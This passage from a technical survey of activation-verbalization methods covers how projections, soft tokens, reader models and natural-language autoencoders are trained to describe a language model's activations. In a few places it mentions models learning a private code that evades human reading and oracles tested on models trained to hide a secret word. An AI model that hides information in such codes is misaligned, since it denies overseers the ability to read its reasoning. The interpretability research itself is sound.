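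These controls make label count an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that dimension is the cause, because neither changed the number of dimensions. The labels also differ in quality. A language model wrote the topic labels from the name of the topic, and Pepper and colleagues filtered out inconsistent sets. SAE labels are guesses from examples and are often poor. Paraphrasing a wrong label gives six wrong labels, which a large matrix can memorise. Reducing the SAE features to 200 dimensions and retraining would test the effect of dimension more directly.

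The amount of data also matters. The two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B both came from layer 20, but one has about 16,000 features and the other 131,000. With the smaller SAE, scalar affine had the lowest loss at 1.960, every increase in rank raised it, and the full matrix reached 2.327. With the larger one, adding a rank-64 term lowered the loss from 2.008 to 1.879, much as on Llama, and the full matrix had a loss of 1.986.

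The form with the lowest loss doesn't always give the best descriptions. For the larger Gemma SAE, 39% of the texts written to match a description activated the feature when the description came from the scalar affine form, compared with 37% for the full matrix and 33% for rank 64, which had the lowest loss of the three. On Llama-3.3-70B, the low-rank term raised the rate from 67% to 70%. So the lower loss from a low-rank term is weak evidence for including it.

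A full matrix is also easier to justify when each example provides more to fit. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, wanted to use one fine-tuned reader, Gemma 3 27B, on features from the 1B and 4B models of the same family. They ran ordinary text through the small and the large model and fitted an affine map from one model's activations to the other's:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \frac{1}{N d_t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i + b - y_i \rVert^2$$

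Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' activations for the same token in the same text, and $d_t$ is the width of the larger model. Every token supplies a full vector as its target, so nobody has to write labels. The method requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

The bias cancels when this map is used. Meng and colleagues add a feature's direction $v$ to the reader's running vectors, so they need only the change that $v$ causes, and $(W(x + v) + b) - (Wx + b) = Wv$. Their reader had already learned from examples what an explanation looks like, which fits the view that much of the bias's value in a frozen model comes from indicating what kind of answer to write.

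### One projection for all layers

A single projection can work about as well across all layers as a separate one for each, even though representations drift with depth. Pepper and colleagues compared the two approaches using scalar affine projections for Llama Scope features from all 32 layers. They trained one projection per layer, and a single projection on the pooled features with no information about which layer each feature came from. By a lenient measure, the single projection gave an accurate description for 65.7% of features, the separate projections for 64.7%, and the untrained method for 41.0%.

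They offer two explanations. Directions may keep their meaning across layers well enough for the same map to work everywhere. Alternatively, the bias may account for most of the effect by acting as a general-purpose soft token that steers the model towards a suitable description whatever the layer.

The experiment can't distinguish between them, partly because a scalar affine projection trained on one layer can learn a different scale and shift but can't undo a rotation of the directions. If drift is mostly rotation, 32 separate projections would have almost no advantage over the pooled one. The pooled projection also had far more training vectors, which may be why it did slightly better.

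A second experiment used full matrices, which can rotate vectors. For each of four Qwen-2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, Pepper and colleagues pooled topic vectors from the middle half of the layers and trained one matrix on them. Each matrix worked on all the layers it was trained on, again without information about which layer a vector came from. The experiment had no layer-specific matrices for comparison, so it doesn't show whether sharing a matrix reduces accuracy. One shared projection is still the sensible choice for most purposes, because it saves a lot of training.

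### Larger projections and several soft tokens

All six forms produce one soft token. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) describes larger projections that turn one activation into many soft tokens. In its main set-up, the activation comes from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and has 4,096 entries, while the reader is Qwen3-4B, whose embeddings have 2,560. The scaled activation $\alpha h$ has too many entries to serve as an embedding, so the projection has to include at least one matrix.

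The first design is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that alternates matrices with a nonlinear function:

$$z = \text{GELU}(W_1\,\text{LayerNorm}(h) + b_1), \qquad [x_1; \dots; x_n] = \text{reshape}(W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}})$$

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, which lets the projection respond to combinations of directions in ways that a single matrix can't. The reshaping step cuts one very long output into $n$ soft tokens. Some versions add a narrower layer, called a bottleneck, before $W_{\text{out}}$. With 64 soft tokens, the output has 163,840 entries, which makes $W_{\text{out}}$ very large. With a bottleneck of width 3,072, $W_{\text{out}}$ contains 503 million of the projection's 540 million parameters.

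The second design, the Q-Former, comes from models that connect images to text. It has three steps:

1. A matrix expands the activation into a few context vectors, usually eight.
2. A set of learned query vectors, one per soft token and the same for every activation, attends to the context vectors through one or more attention blocks.
3. The queries, which now contain information from the activation, become the soft tokens.

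In this design, each extra soft token adds only one query of 2,560 parameters, compared with nearly 8 million parameters in the MLP with the 3,072-dimensional bottleneck.

For each variant, UAV's designers first trained the projection to reproduce the source text, then trained it together with a LoRA on the reader to answer questions about that text. These are the losses on held-out questions:

| Projection | Soft tokens | Size of projection | Size of LoRA | Loss |
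|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no bottleneck | 64 | 860M | 132M | 1.674 |
| MLP, bottleneck 1,024 | 64 | 195M | 132M | 1.680 |
| MLP, bottleneck 2,048 | 64 | 367M | 132M | 1.682 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 64 | 540M | 132M | 1.688 |
| MLP | 8 | 100M | 132M | 1.683 |
| MLP | 16 | 163M | 132M | 1.692 |
| MLP | 128 | 1,044M | 132M | 1.741 |
| Q-Former, 1 block, 8 context vectors | 64 | 163M | 33M | 1.682 |
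| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 8 context vectors | 64 | 399M | 33M | 1.686 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 16 context vectors | 64 | 483M | 33M | 1.676 |
| Q-Former, 2 blocks, 8 context vectors | 64 | 241M | 132M | 1.639 |

Most of the differences are small. Five runs of one configuration with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.001. Differences of 0.01 are therefore probably not due to chance, but they give little reason to prefer one design over another.

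The best MLP has no bottleneck, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* suggests that a bottleneck may discard useful information. If that were the only reason, a wider bottleneck should do better than a narrow one, but the narrow one does slightly better. Removing the bottleneck also removes a layer, which may make the projection easier to train.

More soft tokens didn't help either. Eight did as well as 64 with less than a fifth of the learned numbers, and 128 did clearly worse. According to the paper, too many soft tokens add redundancy or noise and make training harder. Every soft token also comes from the same activation of 4,096 numbers, and two soft tokens of 2,560 numbers each already have room for all of them. Additional tokens can spread the information out so that it is easier for the reader to use, but they can't add any. They also make an MLP projection much larger.

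The paper nevertheless recommends about as many soft tokens as the longest input has, here 64, although its own results don't support that number over eight. (A note to the table says that the runs with different token counts had no bottleneck. Their sizes fit only a bottleneck of 3,072, and the 64-token run matches the one with that bottleneck exactly.)

A Q-Former had the lowest loss in the table, and its designers adopted that version. But its LoRA was also four times the size of the one used with the other Q-Formers. The MLPs had an equally large LoRA, but in most cases it was trained at a tenth of the learning rate. For reasons like these, the paper's appendix warns against comparing the two families directly. The tests also don't show that a nonlinear projection is necessary, because they didn't include a plain matrix.

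Other work combines an MLP with a direct path for the activation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a projection to recover a short passage from the activation at its last token. Each soft token is

$$x_i = \text{LayerNorm}(W_s h + g_i\,\tilde{x}_i)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the MLP's output for that token and $g_i$ is a learned number that controls how much of it to add. If the subject and the reader have the same width, $W_s$ is simply the identity. This resembles scalar affine plus low rank, in that the activation passes through whole and the learned part only corrects it. With 640,000 training passages and a frozen reader, the projection recovered about half the words of 16-token passages. The results improved steadily from 10,000 passages upwards, though the last doubling brought less.

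Better training can matter more than a new design. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues kept UAV's Q-Former, with eight context vectors and 64 soft tokens, but changed its training. They sampled several reconstructions of each text and trained the projection and a LoRA to prefer the better ones. With Qwen3-4B reading Llama's activations, the score for answering questions from the reconstructed text rose from 0.39 to 0.62 out of 1.

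### Matching the form to the data

For SAE features, a scalar affine projection is the best starting point. It is hard to overfit, and with an SAE of 16,000 features, no larger projection had a lower loss. With 100,000 features or more, adding a rank-64 term is worth trying, but the choice should depend on the quality of the descriptions as well as the loss.

Topic vectors from a single form of prompt work better with a larger projection. On Llama, the scalar affine projection identified 79% of the topics and the full matrix 94%. The gap was much wider on Qwen-2.5-7B, where scalar affine identified only 8%, compared with 53% for the full matrix and 51% for rank 64. The few thousand parameters of a scalar affine projection are therefore not enough for every model, and rank 64 is the safer choice for anyone who can train only one projection.

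For a new kind of vector, principal component analysis gives a rough idea of whether a full matrix is safe. It probably is if a few hundred directions hold most of the variance and there are tens of thousands of labelled vectors. This rule of thumb comes mainly from one comparison between topics and SAE features, so a low-rank version is worth training as well.

A reader whose width differs from the source model's always needs a matrix. If the two models share a tokenizer and the reader can already explain its own activations, the matrix can be fitted on unlabelled text, without descriptions. An MLP or a Q-Former makes more sense for recovering whole passages, where hundreds of thousands of training texts are easy to collect. For that task, eight soft tokens are a reasonable first try.

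The test set should contain only vectors that don't appear in training under any label. Otherwise, the vector for a topic with 17 labels could end up in both the training and test sets, and a projection that had memorised it would appear to generalise.

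## Collecting training data and setting the training objective

Researchers train the projection on pairs of activations and texts, adjusting it until the model that reads the soft token gives the right text a high probability. They can't train it on examples of correct soft tokens, because nobody knows in advance which soft token will make a model describe an activation correctly. The choice of pairs strongly affects what the descriptions are about.

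### The loss and its gradient

Suppose the label for an activation $h$ has the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Pepper and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy, averaged over those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(y_t \mid x,\, f(h),\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt around the placeholder and $f(h)$ is the soft token. During training, the reader processes the whole label at once instead of generating text, and gives each token a probability based on the correct tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing. It is fast, but it makes some tokens too easy to predict. After "the composer who wrote the opera Eugene", a model will predict "Onegin" with or without the activation, so that token contributes almost nothing to training the projection.

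Only the projection's parameters change. The gradient still has to pass back through the frozen reader, from the label tokens to the placeholder's position. Let $z$ be the soft token and $g = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial z$ the gradient that arrives there. Each entry of $g$ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the matching entry of $z$ increased. For a scalar affine projection, $z = \alpha h + b$, and the chain rule gives

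$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} = g \cdot h$$

For example, if $h = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $g = (-2, 1)$, the gradient is $(-2, 1)$ for the bias and $-1.2 + 0.8 = -0.4$ for the scale. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds $(0.2, -0.1)$ to the bias and 0.04 to the scale.

Training averages these gradients over a batch. Gradients that would move the bias in different directions mostly cancel, leaving the shift that helps the batch as a whole. The bias therefore captures what the labels have in common. For the scale, each example's gradient is a single number, which is negative when a longer activation would lower the loss.

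For a full matrix, the gradient is the outer product $g h^\top$. A step of size $\eta$ on one activation $h$ changes the matrix's output for another activation $h'$ by

$$\Delta(W h') = -\eta \, g \, (h \cdot h')$$

If the two activations are at right angles, the change is zero, so the matrix can learn a label for one without affecting the other. Two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.07 in 200. SAE features aren't random directions, and the optimiser isn't plain gradient descent, but the formula shows how a full matrix can memorise SAE labels one by one. The topic vectors overlap more, so what the matrix learns from one topic carries over to others.

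### Why not fit the vectors directly

Training through the reader is slow because every step runs a language model forwards and backwards. Fitting the map by regression would take less compute, but it requires a target vector for each activation. There is no obvious target among the input embeddings, since no row of the embedding table stands for "backpropagation in neural network training".

Even with good targets, a close fit doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use the result. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* tested this with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Both models read the same context and the same multi-step reasoning question. A linear map translated the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space, and the translated activations were inserted about two-thirds of the way through the larger model. On vectors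 scaled to length one, the map's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's real activations and explained 88% of their variance.

| What happened to the larger model's running vectors | Answers containing the right phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own vectors went back in through the same code | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the translated vectors was added (best setting) | 9.3% |
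| Translated vectors replaced them | 0.3% |
| Translated vectors, rescaled to the usual length, replaced them | 0.8% |
| Translated vectors from a different question replaced them | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the usual length replaced them | 0.0% |

The larger model had the whole question in its own prompt, so the translated vectors only had to avoid harming its performance. Replacing the model's own vectors with the translated ones destroyed nearly all of its limited ability, even after rescaling. Vectors from the right question were not clearly better than vectors from the wrong one. Adding the translated vectors gave a small gain, which could be due to chance.

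A cosine similarity of 0.97 still means an angle of about 14 degrees, which leaves an error nearly a quarter as long as the vector itself. Regression also treats all errors of the same size alike, while the receiving model may depend on directions that vary little and so contribute little to the fit. Cross-entropy computed through the receiving model penalises an error only if it changes the probability of the label.

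The study used two different models and a point in the middle of the network, so it doesn't directly test projections into input embeddings. Regression can also work when conditions are easier. Meng and colleagues used their regression-fitted map to pass SAE features from Gemma 3 1B to the 27B reader, which had already learned to explain such vectors. They also added a single direction to the reader's running vectors instead of replacing them. The resulting explanations agreed with the reference labels for 18.2% of features, compared with 17.6% for a 1B reader trained on its own features. For features from the 4B model, agreement was 32.8% with the map and 37.6% with the 4B model's own reader. A frozen reader hasn't been trained to explain such vectors, so the projection has to learn from the reader's own loss.

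### Labelled features

SAE features are convenient because other researchers have already labelled them. Pepper and colleagues used 45,418 features of Llama-3.1-8B from Goodfire's SAE and 61,521 features of Llama-3.3-70B, as well as the Llama Scope collection. For each feature, an SAE has an encoder vector, which helps detect the feature, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds when it rebuilds an activation. Pepper and colleagues trained on the decoder vectors, which represent the feature's direction in activation space more directly.

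Many of the machine-written labels are poor. The label for the event-handling feature mentions only completing a code snippet, and just 2% of the texts written to match that label activated the feature. Pepper and colleagues argue that a projection can still give better descriptions than the labels it was trained on, just as a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points around it. That should work for random errors, but the projection will also learn any omissions the labels share. For example, labels based only on the texts that activate a feature can miss its effect on the model's output.

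Meng and colleagues filtered the labels before training. A language model judged whether the texts that activated a feature shared a coherent pattern, whether the label was specific, and how consistently the texts supported it. This removes many bad labels but also favours features that are easy to explain. The test features passed through a similar filter, so results on them probably overstate how well the method works on an SAE as a whole.

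### Topic vectors

Building the Wikipedia dataset requires only the subject model and another language model to write labels. Pepper and colleagues started from about 50,000 article titles that Wikipedia's editors consider essential to an encyclopedia. For each title, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a prompt beginning "Tell me about" and five descriptions of the topic. They ran this step four times and merged the results, which gave 6 to 20 descriptions per topic, 16.9 on average. Each description had to identify the topic uniquely, so "Heinrich Heine" was acceptable but a phrase that could fit any nineteenth-century German poet was not.

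Claude sometimes interpreted the same title differently across runs. For example, "Left Ginza" is part of the scripture of Mandaeism, but some of Claude's descriptions placed it in Tokyo. Claude therefore scored each set of descriptions for consistency from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only sets that scored 9 or 10. This left 49,637 of 50,005 topics, with about 840,000 descriptions. Generating the descriptions cost roughly $300.

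The subject model then processed each prompt to produce the contrastive vectors. The procedure works for any model with accessible activations, including Qwen-2.5, for which no good public SAEs existed.

### What the two kinds of labels teach

The difference between the datasets is clearest when the activation is zero, so that the soft token is just the bias. Llama generated "references to specific locations and their characteristics" with a projection trained on Llama Scope labels, and a description of the composer of *Eugene Onegin* with one trained on topics.

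Pepper and colleagues tested how label style affects descriptions by training a scalar affine projection on Goodfire labels in capital letters. All the descriptions were in capitals at an injection scale of 0.5, but only 1.4% were at 5.5, because the activation outweighed the projection's bias. The descriptions were about as accurate as those from ordinary labels. With the best scale selected for each feature, 60.7% of matching texts activated the feature, compared with 61.8% for ordinary labels, so users can choose whether to capitalize labels without losing much accuracy.

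The content of the labels matters more. Scalar affine projections trained on SAE features identified fewer than 9% of held-out topics, against 79% for the one trained on topics. In the other direction, the results depended on the model:

| Training data for the scalar affine projection | Llama Scope features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the same kind of SAE | 46.1% | 38.9% |
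| Wikipedia topics | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| None (untrained injection) | 30.1% | 28.5% |

The percentages are the share of matching texts that activated the feature. On Gemma, training on topics was worse than no training at all.

Ordinary activations mix many kinds of information, so neither dataset matches them exactly. Pepper and colleagues compared the methods on the statements with an unstated intermediate name, such as Plato. For each of 500 statements, they sampled descriptions at every layer and many token positions, and counted a success if any description contained the name. The topic-trained projection succeeded on 91% of statements, the SAE-trained one on 66%, and untrained injection on 56%. Sampling thousands of descriptions per statement makes success easier, but this applied equally to all three methods.

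With the SAE-trained projection, the model often named the current token instead of the intermediate entity. The projection had learned this from its labels, since many SAE features represent a particular token. Topic vectors are better for finding out what a passage is about, but they provide few examples of how to describe grammar, spelling or code. Training one projection on both datasets would be an obvious next step, but Pepper and colleagues don't report doing so.

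### Recovering the text

Any text can supply training data if the task is to recover the words that led to an activation. In the first training stage of *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the projection turns the activation at position $i$ into soft tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and the frozen reader has to predict the text up to that position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\frac{1}{i+1} \sum_{j=0}^{i} \log p\left(t_j \mid z_1, \dots, z_n,\, t_0, \dots, t_{j-1}\right)$$

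The 469,000 training texts include encyclopedia entries, scientific abstracts, news, tweets and requests to chatbots, none longer than 64 tokens. Nobody has to describe an activation, and the target is always correct. But the projection learns to convey what the text said, whether or not the subject model was using that information.

This stage is useful mainly as preparation for training on questions. With the frozen reader, the projection it produced only modestly improved answers to questions about the text. But skipping it and training directly on questions lowered every measure of answer quality. The drop was largest with the full set of questions, so more data in the second stage did not make up for the missing first stage.

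Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar task called PastLens, in which the reader receives one activation and has to reproduce between 1 and 50 of the tokens before it. They trained readers on 16,000 to 3 million such sequences, then on questions and answers. Too much PastLens training made some readers ignore the question. On a test about hints in a model's reasoning, the readers trained on 2 and 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering.

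### Questions and answers

A description of an activation may leave out what the user wants to know, but a model trained to answer questions about activations lets the user ask for it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, built 16,732 examples by giving a model an instruction that changes its behaviour, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary message about, say, the colour of the sky. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, expanded them into dialogues, and wrote questions and answers about them. Some questions are about what the instruction was, and others are about what follows from it, such as how the assistant will speak. The instruction gives a goal in 4,670 examples, a persona in 3,359, and information in 8,703.

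A reader could answer many of these questions just by detecting the word "pirate" in the activations at the instruction's own tokens. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes withheld those activations and supplied only those from the user's message. The instruction can still affect these, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. The researchers also varied whether the activations came from the instruction, the message, or the message and the reply. In early experiments without such measures, the reader often failed to generalise.

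They took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and inserted them at layer 0 of a copy, which they then fine-tuned. They chose these layers after a sweep. Their explanation is that the middle layers have the richest representations, and inserting at layer 0 leaves the most layers to process them.

The answers in this dataset describe the instruction given to the subject model, which doesn't always match the model's behaviour. Pan and colleagues found that models don't always follow a simple role-playing instruction, so they strengthened the wording and had a more capable model write some of the replies. Those replies match the labels, but the subject model is then processing another model's words. A reader trained on such examples learns which instructions the subject received, and learns about its behaviour only indirectly.

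According to a summary by Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on this dataset and two other kinds of task. They turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive. They also trained the oracle to predict the text before or after the activation's position. Across four models, oracles trained on more of these tasks did better, and both the amount and the variety of data helped. Predicting the following text is worth including because the answer isn't in the words the subject has already processed, although a good language model can often predict it from them.

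*Universal Activation Verbalizer* used far more questions, about 950,000 on 245,000 passages. Qwen3-14B wrote them under rules meant to keep the answer out of the question. A question about a Wikipedia entry had to use "this person" or "this place" instead of the name, have at most 15 words, and not repeat four or more consecutive words from the passage. When a passage came with a category, such as a news topic, the answer couldn't be just the category name. The designers also wrote 51 versions of the request for a summary so that the reader wouldn't depend on one wording.

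Training a reader on a new kind of question later can make it worse at the tasks it learned earlier. One reader was trained on classification and summaries, then on factual questions alone. On a measure of similarity in meaning, its score on facts rose from 0.143 to 0.366, but its score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together gave 0.361 on facts and 0.314 on the original tasks, so it's better to mix them from the start.

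Most of this evidence comes from readers whose own weights changed. Pepper and colleagues suggest training a projection for a frozen reader on varied questions, but leave that for future work. It isn't clear how well this would work, because the projection doesn't see the question and has to produce one soft token that the reader can use to answer any of them.

### Rebuilding the activation

All the methods above need a text that someone treats as the right answer. An NLA, the pair of models described earlier, replaces that text with a test: can a second model rebuild the activation from the description? If $z$ is now a description written by the reader and $R$ is the second model, or reconstructor, the loss is

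$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, since its output is a vector. The reader can't, because it produces words by sampling, and no gradient passes through a sampled word. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method called GRPO, and each training step works as follows:

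1. The reader samples several descriptions of each activation in the batch.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. The reward is the squared error with its sign reversed.
3. GRPO compares the rewards for the same activation, making descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.
4. The reconstructor takes a regression step on the same descriptions, with the original activations as targets.

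Suppose four descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely, while the other two have no effect. Comparing descriptions of the same activation keeps the reader from being rewarded just because an activation was easy to rebuild.

This loss doesn't require readable English, so the two models could learn a private code as long as the reconstructor could decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first started both models as plain copies of the subject model. The reader had never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding, and it wrote nonsense. In some of these runs, the text got even worse while the FVE rose.

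The researchers solved this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The researchers then fine-tuned the reader to produce each list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of steps adding about the same amount. A penalty on drifting from a reference model also helped keep the text readable.

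The warm start affects the final descriptions. Their layout of short paragraphs with headings comes from Claude's summaries and persisted throughout training. The prompt also asked Claude to imagine what a language model was thinking about, though Claude saw only the text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When an NLA description sounds like an account of the model's thoughts, some of that tone may come from the warm start. A higher FVE shows that the description as a whole contains more information about the activation, but individual statements in it may still be false.

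Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, at about the same time. Like theirs, it has a reader, a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift.

They also tested whether NLA training prepares a reader to answer questions by fine-tuning NLA readers on Pan and colleagues' data. These readers did better than one with no earlier training on activations. But the warm-started reader sometimes beat those that had also gone through reinforcement learning, and PastLens was often about as good and required fewer resources. Rewording the questions shifted scores by up to 10%, so small differences are weak evidence that one reader is better. Training on text recovery is the more practical preparation for a reader that will answer specific questions, while the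 case for NLAs is strongest when the user doesn't yet know what to ask.

### How much data and computing time

A few tens of thousands of labelled vectors are enough to train a scalar affine projection. Pepper and colleagues trained on different fractions of the Goodfire features and found diminishing returns beyond 20,000 to 30,000. The curve had much the same shape when they tested on Llama Scope features, so the gains from extra data carried over to features from a different SAE. A projection with so few parameters should level off early, and larger projections may benefit from more data.

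A tuned reader also learns much of the task from little data. Meng and colleagues measured agreement with reference labels on 1,000 held-out features:

| Training pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% |

Each size was run only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Questions about whole passages seem to need more training data. The answers in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* were still improving as the number of questions grew from 200,000 to 951,000.

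For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Pepper and colleagues' projections took 4 to 6 hours to train on one A100 GPU. For models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, they took 9 to 15 hours on three A100s, or 27 to 45 GPU-hours, though the paper elsewhere gives about 10 GPU-hours for a model of this size. Nearly all of this time is spent running the frozen reader, because the projection is tiny.

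Using a smaller reader therefore saves a lot of compute. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares a 12-billion-parameter model reading its own activations with a 4-billion-parameter model reading them. With the smaller reader, one pass through the data took 2.7 GPU-hours instead of 7.1 in the first stage, and 11.6 instead of 26.5 in the second. The loss on held-out questions rose from 1.600 to 1.659. The researchers computed the activations once and stored them, so the larger model didn't have to stay in memory during training.

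NLAs take much more compute to train. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. It raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Pepper and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 256 and a weight decay of 0.01. The learning rate rose over the first 10 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. They capped the gradient norm at 0.5. They don't report how results change with these values, so the settings are only a starting point.

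The initial value of $\alpha$ and the number of passes through the data deserve more attention. When the activations have length one and the bias starts at zero, the initial $\alpha$ sets the length of the soft token before training. It was 5 for the 8B model and 30 for the 70B model. One pass through the data was enough for the topics, because each has many labels, and the limit was five for the smaller datasets.

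## Deciding which parts stay trainable

Training can change the projection, the reader, or both, so anyone setting it up has two decisions to make. One is whether the reader's own weights should change at all. The other is whether the projection should keep learning once the reader can use its soft tokens. Existing methods combine the answers in different ways:

| Arrangement | Projection | Reader | Used by |
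|---|---|---|---|
| Projection only | Learns | Keeps its original weights | Pepper and colleagues |
| Reader only | None; a fixed rule sets the vector's length | Learns | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues |
| Projection first, then both | Learns, then keeps learning | Keeps its original weights, then learns a LoRA | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* |
| Both from the start | Learns | Learns a LoRA | Zhao and colleagues |
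| New projection for an old reader | Learns from scratch for a new subject model | Keeps the LoRA it learned with another subject | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (adapter-only transfer) |

One could also train the projection first, then freeze it and train only the reader. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) does not include such a run, so the evidence on the second decision is indirect.

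### Keeping the reader frozen

Pepper and colleagues give two main reasons for leaving the reader alone. The first is that a frozen reader is still the model under study. If a model has some special ability to interpret its own activations, fine-tuning might weaken it, and they regard a frozen model as the most conservative choice. (Whether models have such an ability is a separate question.)

Fine-tuning can change the representations under study only if the activations come from the tuned weights. To avoid this, a LoRA can be switched off while the subject model processes its text, or the reader can be a separate copy of the model. In both cases, the activations are unchanged and fine-tuning affects only the reader.

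The second reason is that a small projection has less room to learn spurious patterns. A scalar affine projection treats every activation in the same way, so it can't learn different stock answers for different groups of activations, as a LoRA with millions of parameters can. This argument holds for scalar affine projections but not for every frozen-reader method. A full-matrix projection for Llama-3.1-8B has 16.8 million parameters, more than the approximately 10.5 million in a rank-4 LoRA on all of the model's linear layers.

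Pepper and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by training activation oracles with a rank-4 LoRA on their own datasets:

| Test | Projection, frozen reader | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out topics identified | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Matching texts that activated the SAE feature | 59.2% | 62.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the difference on topics could be chance, but the difference on SAE features probably isn't. The projection for topics was a full matrix, while the one for SAE features was scalar affine, with 4,097 parameters. On SAE features, the LoRA used thousands of times as many parameters and gained about three points.

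This is good evidence that a frozen reader is enough for short descriptions of topics and features. But we can conclude little from it about tuning in general, because rank 4 is small (UAV uses rank 64) and both methods were trained to describe vectors rather than to answer varied questions about them.

Saving compute is a weak reason to freeze the reader, because the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen reader to reach the projection.

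### Tuning the reader to answer questions

A chat model can already follow questions about text. The difficulty is getting it to apply a question to a soft token. UAV's component tests show how much each part contributes to this. The reader got questions about a short passage but never the passage itself, and the researchers removed or replaced parts of the system:

- The original reader, with no soft tokens, did poorly, especially on facts. The questions therefore weren't easy to answer from general knowledge.
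- Soft tokens from a randomly initialised projection didn't help.
- The projection from the first training stage, used with the original reader, gave only the modest improvement mentioned earlier.
- The tuned reader without soft tokens did much better on comprehension questions, such as those about a text's tone, but remained weak on facts and summaries.
- The complete system was the best on facts and summaries.

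UAV's designers conclude that tuning the reader mainly teaches it the task, while the projection supplies the information about the passage. The results fit this, but two of the comparisons are confounded. The LoRA was trained with soft tokens present, so removing them at test time took away an input it had learned to use. A LoRA trained from the start without activations would better measure how well a reader can answer from the questions alone. The frozen reader was also at a disadvantage, because its projection was trained only to reproduce text. A projection trained on questions with the reader frozen might have done better, but the tests don't include one.

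The reader may need little change. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes an oracle for Qwen3-8B that replaces the usual LoRA with two learned vectors per layer, one added after attention and one after the feed-forward part. With 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this comes to about 295,000 parameters, compared with 175 million for the LoRA. The training data was nearly the same as for the original oracles.

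On models trained to hide a secret word, the small oracle was almost as accurate as the LoRA. It was clearly worse at recovering biographical facts that researchers had fine-tuned into the subject model, and its results depended more on which text the activations came from. Adding a priming text when collecting the activations raised its accuracy on open-ended biographical questions from 6.8% to 11.5%.

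The added vectors are the same for every activation, so they act like the projection's bias, except that they are spread across all the layers. This fits the earlier finding that a constant shift accounts for much of a model's ability to describe an activation. The reader model seems to need more capacity to describe more detailed facts.

Another test in the same post supports Pepper and colleagues' concern about spurious patterns. On yes-or-no questions about the biographies, the small oracle fell to chance when it received no activation, but the LoRA oracle still got 60% right, presumably because the LoRA had learned something about which answers were likely. These figures may be unreliable, because the post's author suspects that a bug in the original code makes some of the questions vary from run to run.

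Tuning doesn't guarantee that the reader will use everything in the activation either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that an oracle can fail to name a concept even when a linear probe can find it in the activation. A frozen reader could fail in the same way, so this is a reason to test a tuned reader for such failures but not in itself an argument for freezing.

As a middle course, Meng and colleagues froze the embeddings and every layer up to the point where they added the SAE feature, then trained all the later layers. Freezing the early layers preserves the space in which the feature's direction has its meaning. It also let them fit their map from a smaller model using the reader's original weights, because tuning doesn't change the reader's activations at that layer. A method that inserts its soft token at the embeddings has no earlier layers to preserve. Freezing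 the first few layers might still keep the projection's target more stable, but that is a guess.

### Whether the projection should keep learning

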